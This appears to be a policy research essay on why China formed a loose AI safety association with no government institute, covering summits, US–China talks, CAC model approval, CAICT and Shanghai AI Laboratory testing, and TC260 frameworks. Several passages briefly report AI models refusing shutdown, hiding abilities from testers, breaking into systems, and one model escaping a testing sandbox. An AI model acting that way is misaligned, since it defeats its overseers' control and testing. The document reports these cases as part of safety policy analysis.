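The scores use the same rough scale as before, this time for how well the explanation accounts for each fact.

| Fact | What the summit explanation offers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No new government agency | Predicts the opposite, if summits lead governments to copy what they see | 0 |
| A counterpart body all the same | Explains it well: the institutes were on show, and other governments expected counterparts | 1 |
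| A launch only in February 2025 | Explains why the launch was in Paris, but not why China let the Seoul summit pass | ½ |
| An outward-facing network without testing | Explains why a body made for summits faces outward, but not the missing testers | ½ |
| Total | | 2 out of 4 |

One could argue that the launch date deserves a full point because six months was too short for China to prepare anything for the Seoul summit. Japan announced its institute in three months, but it did not have rival cities and ministries competing for the role. On that view, the delay should be counted from Seoul to Paris, the first summit where China could realistically have had something to show.

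Localisation would add part of a point for each of the first and fourth facts. A country adapting a foreign model could drop its government agency and its testers, but localisation would have fit other outcomes just as well.

### If Britain had not invited China

Inviting China to Bletchley was controversial enough that Britain might easily have decided against it. If it had, and nothing else in 2023 had been different, Wu would not have spoken and China would not have signed the declaration. Britain and the United States would still have announced their institutes, and people in Beijing would have read about them the same day.

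Much of what happened later could still have happened with this change. Chinese scientists had already signed the Oxford letter. Tegmark could still have spoken at the BAAI conference in June 2024, and Yao and Zhang could still have called for an institute a month later. The Third Plenum decision came out of the party's own agenda, so it would probably have been the same.

China would probably have lost its part in the International AI Safety Report, or at least its seat on the panel, because the governments at Bletchley commissioned the report and nearly all of them nominated panel members. South Korea, which co-hosted its summit with Britain, might also have left China out. The French summit was much larger and had a broader theme, and France had its own reasons to want a Chinese vice premier to attend, so China could most likely still have had an official side event in Paris.

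If China had not been invited to the summits, its officials might have cared less about having a counterpart to other countries' institutes. Or the snub might have made them more eager for one, perhaps with a different name and working through the United Nations, China's preferred forum.

It is plausible that without the invitation China would have had no counterpart by February 2025, but the odds look no better than even. It is much less likely that China would still have none today, because the scientists already wanted one and officials already wanted a voice in global AI governance before Wu went to England.

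China's attendance at the summits mattered less than the founding of the British and American institutes. The association exists to be their counterpart, so without them it would almost certainly not exist.

Without the Paris summit, the association would probably have launched on a different date but otherwise been much the same. Its name was ready by September 2024, and the next convenient venue was the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, where the association held its second major event. If it had launched there, it would have had a Chinese audience and might have had a website in Chinese.

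## Did geopolitics keep China from founding an institute?

The summits help explain why China wanted a counterpart to the foreign institutes, but not why it didn't create a government agency. Rivalry with the United States is the other obvious possible explanation, but people who blame geopolitics can mean any of three things, each of which predicts a different outcome.

| Claim | The reasoning it attributes to Beijing | What we would expect to see |
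|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | The network's organisers want like-minded partners, so an institute would gain us nothing | No institute and no counterpart while the door stays shut |
| Avoidance | The institute is an American and British design, and we prefer the United Nations and bodies of our own | No institute, and a Chinese alternative with a different purpose |
| Entry | Others have left us out because we have no institute, so we need something that counts as one | A counterpart, fairly soon, built for foreigners to deal with |

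The exclusion and entry claims both start from the founding of the international network without China, but they predict opposite reactions from Beijing. Evidence that the organisers left China out therefore supports neither claim until we know how Beijing responded.

### The San Francisco meeting

China was not invited to the network's first meeting, which the US Commerce Department hosted in November 2024. As DigiChina pointed out, a year earlier China had signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments resolved to support an "internationally inclusive" network of research on frontier AI safety. Some Chinese experts did join individual sessions. Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, had said in September 2024 that officials were still working out which scientists might come.

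The formal reasons for leaving China out were weak. China had no institute, but according to Elmgren and Guest, neither did Australia or Kenya, and both received invitations. China had not signed the Seoul statement on institutes, but Kenya had not signed it either.

Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, written after the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026, describes in a footnote how China was advised while the Biden administration was preparing the San Francisco meeting. Foreign contacts in AI policy told China that it would need an institute even to be considered for an invitation. If so, someone held China to a condition that Kenya and Australia did not have to meet, most likely because the organisers trusted those two governments more. But Sheehan does not identify the contacts, who may have been guessing at what the organisers would accept.

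This account weakens the exclusion claim in its simplest form. An institute would have bought China something, namely a chance of getting in.

Geopolitics may still have played a subtler part, if the risk of rejection put Beijing off founding an institute. DigiChina reported private speculation to this effect, and Elmgren and Guest had made a similar argument in November 2024. They thought China would be embarrassed if it copied a Western model to join a Western-led group and was then left out.

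A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this fear could affect the choice. Suppose that a seat in the network is worth 10 to Beijing, that a public rejection costs 5, and that an institute otherwise pays for itself. If *p* is the chance of admission, founding an institute is worthwhile when

10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) > 0

This is true when *p* is more than one in three. Suppose China puts forward a loose association that no ministry has publicly endorsed. Rejection is then less embarrassing, a loss of only 1, so the attempt is worthwhile when *p* is more than 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. A government that wanted a seat but doubted it would get one could reasonably prefer the association.

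The calculation assumes that an association is as likely to be admitted as an institute. That is doubtful, because members might not take a body without staff seriously. It also assumes that a government would found an institute mainly to get a seat in the network. But the British and American institutes opened a year before the network met, and their founders wanted advanced models tested whether or not there was a network to join. If China wanted a testing agency for its own use, fear of rejection by the network would be no reason to go without one.

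The association's launch could have tested the exclusion claim, because it gave China a body to put forward. DigiChina thought in February 2025 that the launch might open the way to membership, but expected opposition to persist, especially after the Chinese company DeepSeek released two strong models. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. We know of no announcement that the association or any other Chinese body has joined, and of no application, so we cannot tell whether China was refused or chose not to apply.

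China still had contact with members of the network while outside it. The British institute met the Beijing institute of the same name in October 2024, and China and the UK later held their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*. Elmgren and Guest thought the United States was more likely than Britain to block Chinese membership, and noted reports that some American officials had opposed China's presence at Bletchley. Any exclusion therefore probably came more from Washington than from the network as a whole.

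### BAAI and the Entity List

The United States has directly restricted one of the association's founding members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). In March 2025, two months into Trump's second term, the Commerce Department added it to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a special licence to receive American technology. Accounts that attribute this decision to the Biden administration may be confusing BAAI with Zhipu, the company that had signed the Seoul commitments. The department listed Zhipu in January 2025, in Biden's last days in office.

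BAAI's listing came six weeks after the Paris launch, so it cannot have influenced the association's form. Zhipu's listing came before the launch, but four months after the association's Chinese name had appeared, so at most it could have confirmed a choice that officials were already close to making.

The listings matter more for what happened afterwards. Chinese scientists can still attend meetings after a listing, but joint technical work becomes harder when it involves American software or equipment. An American institute that wanted to run a test with the association would have had to limit its dealings with one of the eight founders. Chinese companies may also have learned from Zhipu's case that signing an international safety pledge did not protect them from export controls.

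### China's own initiatives

The timing gives the avoidance claim some support, because China stated its preference before any institute existed. The Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supported discussions within the United Nations on setting up an international institution to govern AI, in a passage that MIRI quotes. Chinese officials then promoted the initiative at summits where other governments were promoting institutes.

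Elmgren and Guest also pointed to prestige. China wants to lead in AI governance, so following a trend set by the United States and Britain would look bad. Some people saw the institutes as an English-speaking invention, and even Japan's took its official title from English. Elmgren and Guest expected that a Chinese body would have to look distinct enough to count as China's own contribution. The association's name, its emphasis on development and its attention to poorer countries all fit that expectation.

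China has continued to propose its own bodies. At the World AI Conference in July 2025, it released a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. Concordia AI described the plan's safety proposals as detailed, but its implementation as unclear and the organisation's timeline as vague. Xi promoted the organisation again around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit that autumn, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

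The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization was founded in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 with 29 founding members. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) names eight of them: Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon. None of the eight was a founding member of the international network, though Brazil and Indonesia had attended the Bletchley summit. Speaking at the conference the next day, Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries.

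China may prefer forums in which it helps to write the rules, whether or not they belong to the United Nations. The new organisation sits outside the UN system, although Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. Cai Cuihong, an expert at Fudan University, expressed a similar view in May 2026. According to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Cai wrote that China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks defined by the United States alone, and that AI governance could not become a closed club.

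Officials use similar language. When a reporter asked on 16 November 2026 about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning objected to ideological lines and "closed and exclusive" small circles, according to China News Service. She was speaking for a government outside the group, and her objection doesn't show whether that government would refuse to join if asked.

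China's behaviour suggests that it would often accept. It went to all four summits, and Elmgren and Guest judged that, despite its talk of the UN, it clearly preferred to keep taking part in Western-led gatherings. Chinese spokespeople tend to combine the two positions. On 28 September 2026, according to Xinhua, the foreign ministry called for the UN to have the central role and said in the same answer that it was willing to continue government talks with the United States.

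The dates also count against the idea that China was avoiding the Western model. The action plan and the new organisation came after the association, so officials in 2024 could not have been relying on either as a substitute for an institute. If avoiding the Western model had been their main aim, they could also have done without the association. China now has both a body that calls itself the equivalent of an AI safety institute and an intergovernmental organisation with quite different work. Avoidance explains why the association differs from Western institutes much better than it explains why the association exists.

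### What the entry claim has going for it

Sheehan's footnote is the most direct evidence that being left out pushed China towards creating a counterpart. He writes that China did not want to be left out of the network, and that once it heard membership would require an institute, some leading Chinese experts who cared about safety began pressing the government to form one. The bureaucracy debated the idea through the late summer and autumn of 2024, and parts of it competed to own the new body. Officials eventually chose an association of existing organisations.

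This account suggests that the government did discuss an institute, a question earlier accounts left open. Sheehan and others also heard that the association is under the NDRC, the planning commission, although it isn't formally part of the government. Singer and colleagues had guessed this, and an official from the commission was the first to confirm the government's support.

Sheehan's account warrants caution because he does not name his sources and warns in the same article that outsiders find the internal politics very hard to follow. Chinese experts who wanted an institute also had a motive to stress the foreign condition, since the need for an institute to join the network was probably their most persuasive argument to officials who did not share their fears. The condition may have been real but mattered less to the final decision than to the campaign for an institute. Still, Sheehan's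 account does not depend only on private conversations, because Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin made the same argument publicly in July 2024, when they called for an institute that could join the growing network.

The association's stated purpose of representing China in talks with foreign institutes also fits, as does its launch in front of a foreign audience in Paris.

However, China did not need the association to attend the Paris summit. Sheehan reports that Chinese leaders believed they had been invited to Bletchley at the last minute, whereas the French invited them early and at leader level. China did lack a seat in the network, whose first meeting the Biden administration had hosted. But that administration had left office by the time the founders presented the association, less than three months after the meeting and three weeks after Trump's inauguration.

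The new administration had little interest in AI safety. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China at Biden's National Security Council, says in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Vice President JD Vance and other senior officials openly mocked it, which ruled out talks with China on the subject. By June 2025 the American institute had dropped "safety" from its name. If the association was mainly meant to get China into a club, membership became less attractive within months of the launch. That might be one reason nobody has given the association staff or a budget, though Chinese officials may equally have intended it to stay small from the beginning.

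### The two governments talk directly

Since 2024 the Chinese and American governments have also held talks on AI, and these show which bodies Beijing sends when the subject is serious enough to involve officials.

| Date | Place | Outcome | Who led for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Geneva | First intergovernmental AI talks | Foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania |
| November 2024 | Lima | Biden and Xi affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Xi Jinping |
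| May 2026 | Beijing | Trump and Xi agree to start a government dialogue on AI | Xi Jinping |
| 20 September 2026 | New York | AI dialogue held during trade talks | Vice Premier He Lifeng |
| 23–25 September 2026 | Washington | Agreement on a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Xi Jinping |
| November 2026 | Shenzhen | Trump and Xi discuss AI on the sidelines of the APEC summit | Xi Jinping |

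Elmgren and Guest could not establish which government had asked for the Geneva meeting. Gewirtz has since said that Biden's team pushed hard to put AI safety on the agenda and that Beijing at first gave them "the cold shoulder". Chinese officials resented American export controls and felt that the two countries were already in a heated competition. They changed their minds once they saw that the world expected both countries to lead and that they had little to lose by talking. This is an American official's account, but it suggests that China was reluctant to talk in the months before anyone discussed a Chinese institute, and that its reluctance did not last.

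According to Sheehan, the Chinese delegation in Geneva also included the science ministry, the planning commission, the internet regulator, the industry ministry and the party's foreign affairs commission. The American side came from the National Security Council, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Asia Society blames the lack of follow-up mainly on the choice of generalists, since neither side sent an institution with both the technical skill to assess frontier models and the authority to act. The only concrete result was the Lima statement, which Biden and Xi agreed on in the same month as the San Francisco meeting. Washington was therefore willing to reach an AI agreement with China even while keeping it out of the network.

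The talks then stopped for two years. In Gewirtz's view, they were revived on the American side by Anthropic's Mythos, a model with such strong hacking abilities that the company restricted access to it in April 2026. A month later Trump visited Beijing, and China's foreign ministry announced a government dialogue on AI. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He expected them to start within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to start.

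He Lifeng, who led the Chinese side in New York, is the vice premier responsible for economic relations with the United States. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI discussion in one sentence, after its account of the trade talks. Four days later the commerce ministry called the discussion the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). So the AI talks had moved from a foreign ministry department to the economic officials who negotiate tariffs.

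The Washington agreement followed within the week. The two governments even use different names for their dialogue. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the State Council calls it the "AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both governments promised a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that the channel will work. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Less than two weeks before the New York meeting, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of copying American models by training on their output, and said the Chinese government probably knew. China called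 the accusation groundless. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University was more hopeful, because an alert system requires both sides to admit shared weaknesses but not to trust each other first.

Before the November summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the work of an AI safety institute. Afterwards he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. It is unclear whether the separate round of the dialogue promised for November took place. On 24 November, an article by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese outlet Caixin still described it as due that month, and no list of Chinese participants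 is known.

The association has no visible role in the Geneva or 2026 talks. It did not exist at the time of the first, and published accounts of the second do not mention it. The planning commission, which may be its sponsor, took part in Geneva, and He Lifeng ran the commission before becoming vice premier. These institutional links don't show that anyone consulted the association.

Others do not seem to expect the association to take part either. Sheehan suggested that American negotiators talk to China's internet regulator about testing and to its planning commission about general AI policy. Around the May summit, Concordia AI summarised four Chinese analyses of what the dialogue should do. Two came from scholars at Tsinghua's CISS, the centre led by the association's best-known spokesperson, Fu Ying. One of them, Xiao Qian, proposed technical exchanges on safety evaluation and joint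 exercises for AI-related crises. In the summaries, nobody proposes the association as the channel.

This counts against a strong version of the entry claim, that China needed a counterpart to talk to foreigners about AI safety. China could talk to the United States through ministries whenever both leaders wanted it to. But without an institute, it could not join a technical group whose members were institutes.

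### How the three claims score

The scores again show roughly how well each claim accounts for the four facts.

| Fact | Exclusion | Avoidance | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new government agency | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| A counterpart body all the same | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A launch only in February 2025 | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| An outward-facing network without testing | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Total out of 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Exclusion partly explains why China has no government institute. It accounts for why China saw little point in founding one to gain international membership, but not why it did without one at home. Exclusion also partly explains the timing, since China had reason to wait while it was shut out. But the exclusion had not visibly ended by February 2025, when the association launched.

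Not wanting to copy other countries would explain why China refused to found something called an AI safety institute. It doesn't explain as well why China has no government testing agency under a Chinese name, since that would not have been copying.

The entry explanation, that China wanted to join the international network of AI safety institutes, gets a full point for explaining why China created a counterpart to those institutes. It gets no points for explaining why China didn't create a government agency, because a proper institute would have made a stronger application. It explains why nothing happened before the network began to form in mid-2024, but not why China missed the San Francisco meeting it supposedly wanted to attend. It gets half a point for explaining the association's form. That score could be higher, since Kenya and Australia joined the network without an institute and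 China might have concluded that it didn't need testers, but joint testing was one of the network's main activities.

The entry and exclusion explanations are compatible if exclusion means that China feared rejection. A government that wanted a seat in the network but expected a refusal might well put forward an organization it could disown. Adding exclusion's half point for the absence of a government agency to entry's score gives 2½, against 2 for the summits. The difference is too small to mean much, and the combined explanation overlaps with the summits because the network grew out of the Seoul summit. Adding their scores would count the same influence twice.

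### If China had been invited to San Francisco

In September 2024, the Commerce Department could have invited China to send a delegation on the same terms as Kenya, without asking for an institute first. This would have been a smaller change than full membership, and it was not far from what happened. The two governments had met in Geneva in May, Raimondo's officials were still deciding which scientists to invite, and some Chinese experts came. The main obstacle was probably the American presidential election, which would have made the invitation politically damaging.

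The three claims predict different results:

- If exclusion was decisive, an open door would have given Beijing a reason to found an official institute.
- If avoidance was decisive, little would have changed. Chinese officials might have gone and promoted their own initiative, as they did at Bletchley.
- If entry was decisive, the pressure for a counterpart would have eased, and an existing body could have represented China.

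China would most likely have accepted an invitation, as it had for both summits. It could have sent a vice minister with a few people from CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory. The experts lobbying for an institute could then no longer have argued that China needed one to get in. The chance of an association by February 2025 would have fallen, though not to zero, because the Paris summit was only three months away and India was preparing to present its own institute. China might not have kept its seat for long anyway, since the Trump administration took office in January and put BAAI on the Entity List in March.

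A new government agency would have been the least likely result of an invitation. According to Sheehan, parts of the bureaucracy were still competing that autumn over who would own the new body. An invitation would have given them a deadline, and they might have met it by sending whoever was available.

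## Did China's existing agencies leave no place for a new institute?

Several of the bodies that wanted to host a Chinese institute in autumn 2024 were already doing part of an institute's work. According to the domestic explanation, regulators and state think tanks had divided up this work before anyone proposed a new agency, so a new agency would have had to take some of it from them. If this is right, existing bodies should already have been responsible for nearly all of an institute's work, and the association should have received the rest.

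### Who does an institute's work

| Job | Who does it in China | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| Checking AI services before public release | The internet regulator, CAC | Can refuse approval |
| Testing models for safety | CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory, BAAI | None |
| Writing safety standards | The standards committee TC260 | Indirect, when regulators rely on its standards |
| Warning of flaws and incidents | CNCERT (the national cyber emergency team) and the industry ministry | Warnings and guidance |
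| Speaking to foreign institutes for China | Nobody with a national mandate before February 2025 | None |

In 2024, before the association existed, Elmgren and Guest mapped most of this in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*. They searched English-language reporting, two search engines and Chinese government websites for organisations that did at least one of an institute's jobs, and kept those with close ties to the state. They recommended five to foreign institutes: CAICT for evaluations, Shanghai AI Laboratory for technical research, TC260 for standards, and BAAI and Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance for international cooperation. By their count, CAICT, the Shanghai laboratory and BAAI each did some of all three kinds of work.

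Four of the five are now in the association, if we count the Tsinghua institute through its university. The exception is TC260, the only one that works under a regulator. IAPS, which published the review, noted in August 2025 that it had already described most of the association's members. So the founders mostly brought together organisations that two outsiders had found by searching public sources. The review recorded what these organisations worked on and how close they were to the government, but it did not show that any of them could do what the British institute does.

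### The check before release

China's most powerful tool for controlling AI models is an approval process run by the CAC. Since August 2023, companies have had to go through it before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. It works roughly like this:

1. The company tests its own model and training data against requirements that TC260 published in early 2024.
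2. It files the results with the CAC's provincial office, along with the keywords it blocks and the questions it used for testing.
3. Provincial officials review the file and try out the model themselves.
4. The CAC in Beijing makes the final decision and adds the service to a public register.

Companies that build products on someone else's approved model go through a simpler registration. According to Asia Society, the CAC works with technical bodies such as CNCERT on the assessments.

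The 2024 requirements list 31 risks in five groups. The first is political content, including anything that might incite people to overthrow the state. The others are discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of individuals' rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The company draws at least 1,000 questions from its test bank, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a set of harmless ones.

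None of this measures whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or escape its operators' control. Early versions of the requirements mentioned long-term risks such as deception but set no test for them, and the first draft of the national standard that followed left those risks out, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*. The rules also apply only to services for the public, so a company can use a more powerful model internally without getting approval.

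The approval process weakens one of the main arguments for an institute. British ministers wanted one partly because nobody outside the companies could check the leading models, and their institute still needs a developer's consent. The CAC doesn't need consent, and three months before the Bletchley summit it already had access to the models and the power to keep them off the market. But it had little interest in the questions the British institute studies. Graylin and colleagues found that in 2026 the Chinese authorities were still concerned mainly with information security and content, rather than catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

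This may be changing for AI agents. In May 2026 the CAC and other departments issued guidelines that name "operational loss of control" as a risk, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Under the guidelines, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by an agent, and users should keep the final say over its decisions.

### Who tests for dangerous capabilities

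CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, has the longest record of testing AI in China. It has evaluated other organisations' AI since 2018 and launched an AI safety benchmark in April 2024. Companies register voluntarily, and CAICT issues certificates they can show to customers.

In July 2025 CAICT published tests of 15 models that write computer code, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu's GLM family and two from DeepSeek. ChinAI reported how it graded them:

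| Grade | Models |
|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

Eleven of the 15 were in the two worst grades, but CAICT anonymises most of its results, so customers often cannot tell which model did badly. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a set of CAICT's coding tests showed that most models had too few safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The British institute also tests for this risk.

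Other CAICT tests are closer to the CAC's concerns. In a joint test with the financial technology company Ant Group, CAICT examined the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 model writes out before it answers. It found that 6 percent of these reasoning processes involved sensitive categories and called this a new type of content security risk.

CAICT released a second version of its benchmark in February 2026, adding deception, loss of control, model self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields. According to *AI Safety in China #26*, the year's first results covered agents that run on users' own devices. These agents seldom produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse malicious tasks. The tests CAICT had announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new topics, and it was unclear when it would test the rest. In an earlier report, CAICT had ranked loss of control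 as a medium-to-low priority because it thought this unlikely in the near term. CAICT also admitted in January 2026 that AI safety testing was becoming harder.

Shanghai AI Laboratory has come closest to the kind of testing the first institutes do. In July 2025 it published a risk management framework for frontier AI with Concordia AI. Under the framework, a developer should take stronger precautions when a model crosses a yellow line and suspend development or deployment when it crosses a red line. For a companion report, the laboratory tested recent frontier models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, deception and self-replication. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the laboratory could not rule out that most had also crossed the one for biological and chemical risks.

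In the same month that one member published red lines, the association's members collectively asked companies for much less, in revised commitments that contain no thresholds. The laboratory also builds its own models, and nobody has to act on its results.

Less is known about the tests run by the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. In spring 2026 it released a tool for checking the security of OpenClaw, an AI agent that had spread rapidly in China.

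Organizations outside the Chinese state have filled some of the gap by making the sort of findings that a Chinese government institute would exist to make. Concordia AI, which runs a platform that monitors the risks of frontier models, reported in August 2026 that several models had crossed a key threshold. In the same month, according to Reuters, Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model, got around the British AI Security Institute's testing sandbox, a sealed environment meant to keep a model from reaching anything outside it.

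Chinese law does not require regular red-teaming of frontier models. Zhang Linghan, a law professor quoted by ChinAI, said the system depends mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and on "timely reporting to the government". Standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments but don't require them to.

### Standards have moved faster than testing

TC260 has published a framework for AI safety every September since 2024. The frameworks are not binding, but each has treated loss of control more seriously than the last.

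| Version | Released | What it adds on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9 September 2024 | Future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control |
| 2.0 | 15 September 2025 | AI might make a sudden "leap" in intelligence; preventing loss of control becomes a principle of governance |
| 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | Some models have reportedly refused to shut down, hidden their abilities from testers and broken into real systems |

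*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) concluded that the second version of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* was mainly for a domestic audience. Companies including Alibaba and Huawei helped to write it. The first version (2024) had looked like a document for foreigners because it was presented as a way to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's diplomatic plan of the year before. But it led to a list of planned standards within four months, and some of those, on labelling AI-generated content, were already in force when the paper came out.

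Version 2.0 of the framework also called for "establishing an AI safety assessment system". That call could have led to an institute, but the framework is advice from a standards committee, which cannot create one.

The third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), warns that AI is showing signs of improving itself and that its development could exceed what humans can foresee and control. It proposes work on internationally agreed rules for catastrophic risks and adds an appendix on managing agents. It also calls promoting AI innovation and development the first priority. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 drafted it under the CAC's guidance with specialist bodies, research institutes and companies.

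On 20 March 2026, TC260 gave AI safety its own working group. The subject had previously shared one with others such as quantum computing. At the group's first meeting on 31 March, its chair, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory, called for anticipating frontier risks and for countries to recognise one another's test results. More than 200 organisations attended the second plenary meeting in May and discussed 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). TC260's published priorities for the year include agents, safety guardrails and services that imitate human company, but not tests for weapons-related capabilities.

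China therefore has a regulator that can stop a release, several testers and an active standards committee. It lacks an official body that tests for the worst risks and whose results have consequences. An institute on the British model would have done that testing, but its results would not have had consequences.

### Did the state avoid picking a winner?

CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI were all plausible choices for a national institute, and choosing any of them would have benefited its backers. CAICT belongs to the industry ministry, the Beijing city government and the science ministry fund BAAI, and choosing the Shanghai laboratory would have raised Shanghai's standing. Elmgren and Guest suspected that the bodies Beijing and Shanghai had founded with "AI safety" in their names were also hoping for recognition.

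Singer and colleagues argue that the association let the government avoid this choice. Their argument fits the way the association is set up, since it has no director, no member officially leads it, and members keep their own programmes. It also explains the lack of testing quite well, because a central testing programme would need a laboratory, and someone would have to choose which member's to use.

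The makeup of TC260's working group suggests that positions are commonly shared out this way. Its four vice-chairs come from CNCERT, CAICT, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. But the group does have a chair, Zhou, who comes from Shanghai. The state can evidently choose someone when the work requires it, though heading a committee matters much less than running a national institute.

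A government that has postponed choosing a lead institution at first looks the same as one that has decided never to choose. If Chinese officials were only waiting, one or two of the association's members should eventually take over, and if they were avoiding the choice, the association should stay as it is. Asia Society thinks that talks with the United States could force China to concentrate frontier testing in a smaller group of members, and would welcome that. This hadn't happened by December 2026, which slightly favours the view that officials were avoiding the choice.

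### Too many ministries

Asia Society describes Chinese AI governance as "fragmented by design". The CAC controls online information and algorithms, while the industry ministry handles industrial policy, the planning commission (NDRC) strategy and infrastructure, and the science ministry research. The police and the state security ministry deal with cybercrime and espionage. Party leaders divide these responsibilities too. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, oversees the CAC, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang science and technology, and Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing industry.

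In April 2026, for example, five bodies, including the CAC, the planning commission and the police ministry, jointly issued rules on AI services that imitate human interaction. The same week, ten departments led by the industry ministry issued measures on ethics reviews, according to a Chinese industry weekly.

OpenClaw drew an even wider response. The industry ministry's vulnerability database published a warning on 5 February, and CNCERT followed in mid-March. A week later the state security ministry published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named for the agent's nickname. TC260 drafted a guide to using the software safely, and the industry alliance that CAICT runs tested cloud providers. These agencies reacted within weeks without a central institute, which supports the idea that China had little need for one. But their warnings dealt with flaws in a product already on the market, and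 an institute is supposed to find problems before release.

A new institute would have affected the responsibilities of most of these agencies. As Sheehan pointed out in 2024, it would have needed wide agreement among them. This helps explain why the idea took so long to carry out and why the resulting body took no powers from any of them.

Split authority among existing agencies is a weaker explanation for why China has no government institute. China founded a National Data Administration under the planning commission in 2023, although several ministries already handled data. Split authority therefore makes a new agency difficult but not impossible, and the outcome probably depends on whether the top leaders want one enough to override objections. Authority over AI is also split in the United States, yet the Commerce Department put an institute inside one of its own agencies. China's industry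 ministry could have tried something similar with CAICT, but we don't know whether it did.

### Growth before new constraints

Chinese leaders want AI to raise productivity across the economy, which could have made them wary of an institute that might slow companies down. Sheehan and Singer judge that China weighs development more heavily than risk "in both rhetoric and practice". After its rules on generative AI, the CAC did not rush to issue more binding law and kept its influence through TC260's yearly frameworks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Concordia AI found that when the legislature added AI to the Cybersecurity Law, the new clause created no obligations for developers. Several people whom Graylin and colleagues met in Shanghai also argued that American limits on computing power leave Chinese laboratories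 with less of it for testing.

This is good evidence that China has been reluctant to pass new laws. But an AI safety institute is not a law, and the first ones had no power to constrain anybody. British ministers presented theirs as an alternative to early regulation. Sheehan and Singer think Chinese policy advisers see standards and model evaluations similarly, as guardrails that make burdensome rules unnecessary. A government that puts growth first might well want an institute for that reason.

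China also imposes constraints when it cares about the risk. Its approval process for chatbots is much stricter than anything in Britain or the United States, and its rules on human-like services took effect in July 2026. The priority on growth is more convincing as an explanation of why nobody has made frontier testing compulsory.

The CAC's power to block releases may have given officials a reason not to create a government testing institute. If a government tester found a dangerous capability, the CAC would be under pressure to act, whereas in Britain an alarming test result has no automatic consequences. Officials who wanted to avoid such decisions could leave testing to think tanks that publish anonymous results. There is no public evidence that anyone reasoned this way.

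### Canada, France and India

One objection to all three arguments is that countries without China's rival cities or party system also built their institutes out of existing organisations. Canada launched its institute in November 2024, and France and India announced theirs in January 2025.

| Country | Responsible part of government | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | The federal innovation department | Government researchers and a funded academic programme |
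| France | The prime minister's defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry | The cybersecurity agency, a computer science institute, the national testing laboratory and a unit of digital experts |
| India | The electronics and IT ministry | Universities and research institutes |
| China | None named | Eight member institutions |

The objection refutes any theory that the network form is peculiar to China. A network is cheap and quick to set up, and it uses experts who already have jobs. France created no new legal body. Governments that started late had good reason to choose a network whatever their politics, and we would expect some to do so even if no ministries had ever fought over AI.

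In each of the other countries, a government department is publicly responsible for the institute. Only China has published no charter and named no responsible ministry for its association, although a planning commission official has confirmed the government's support.

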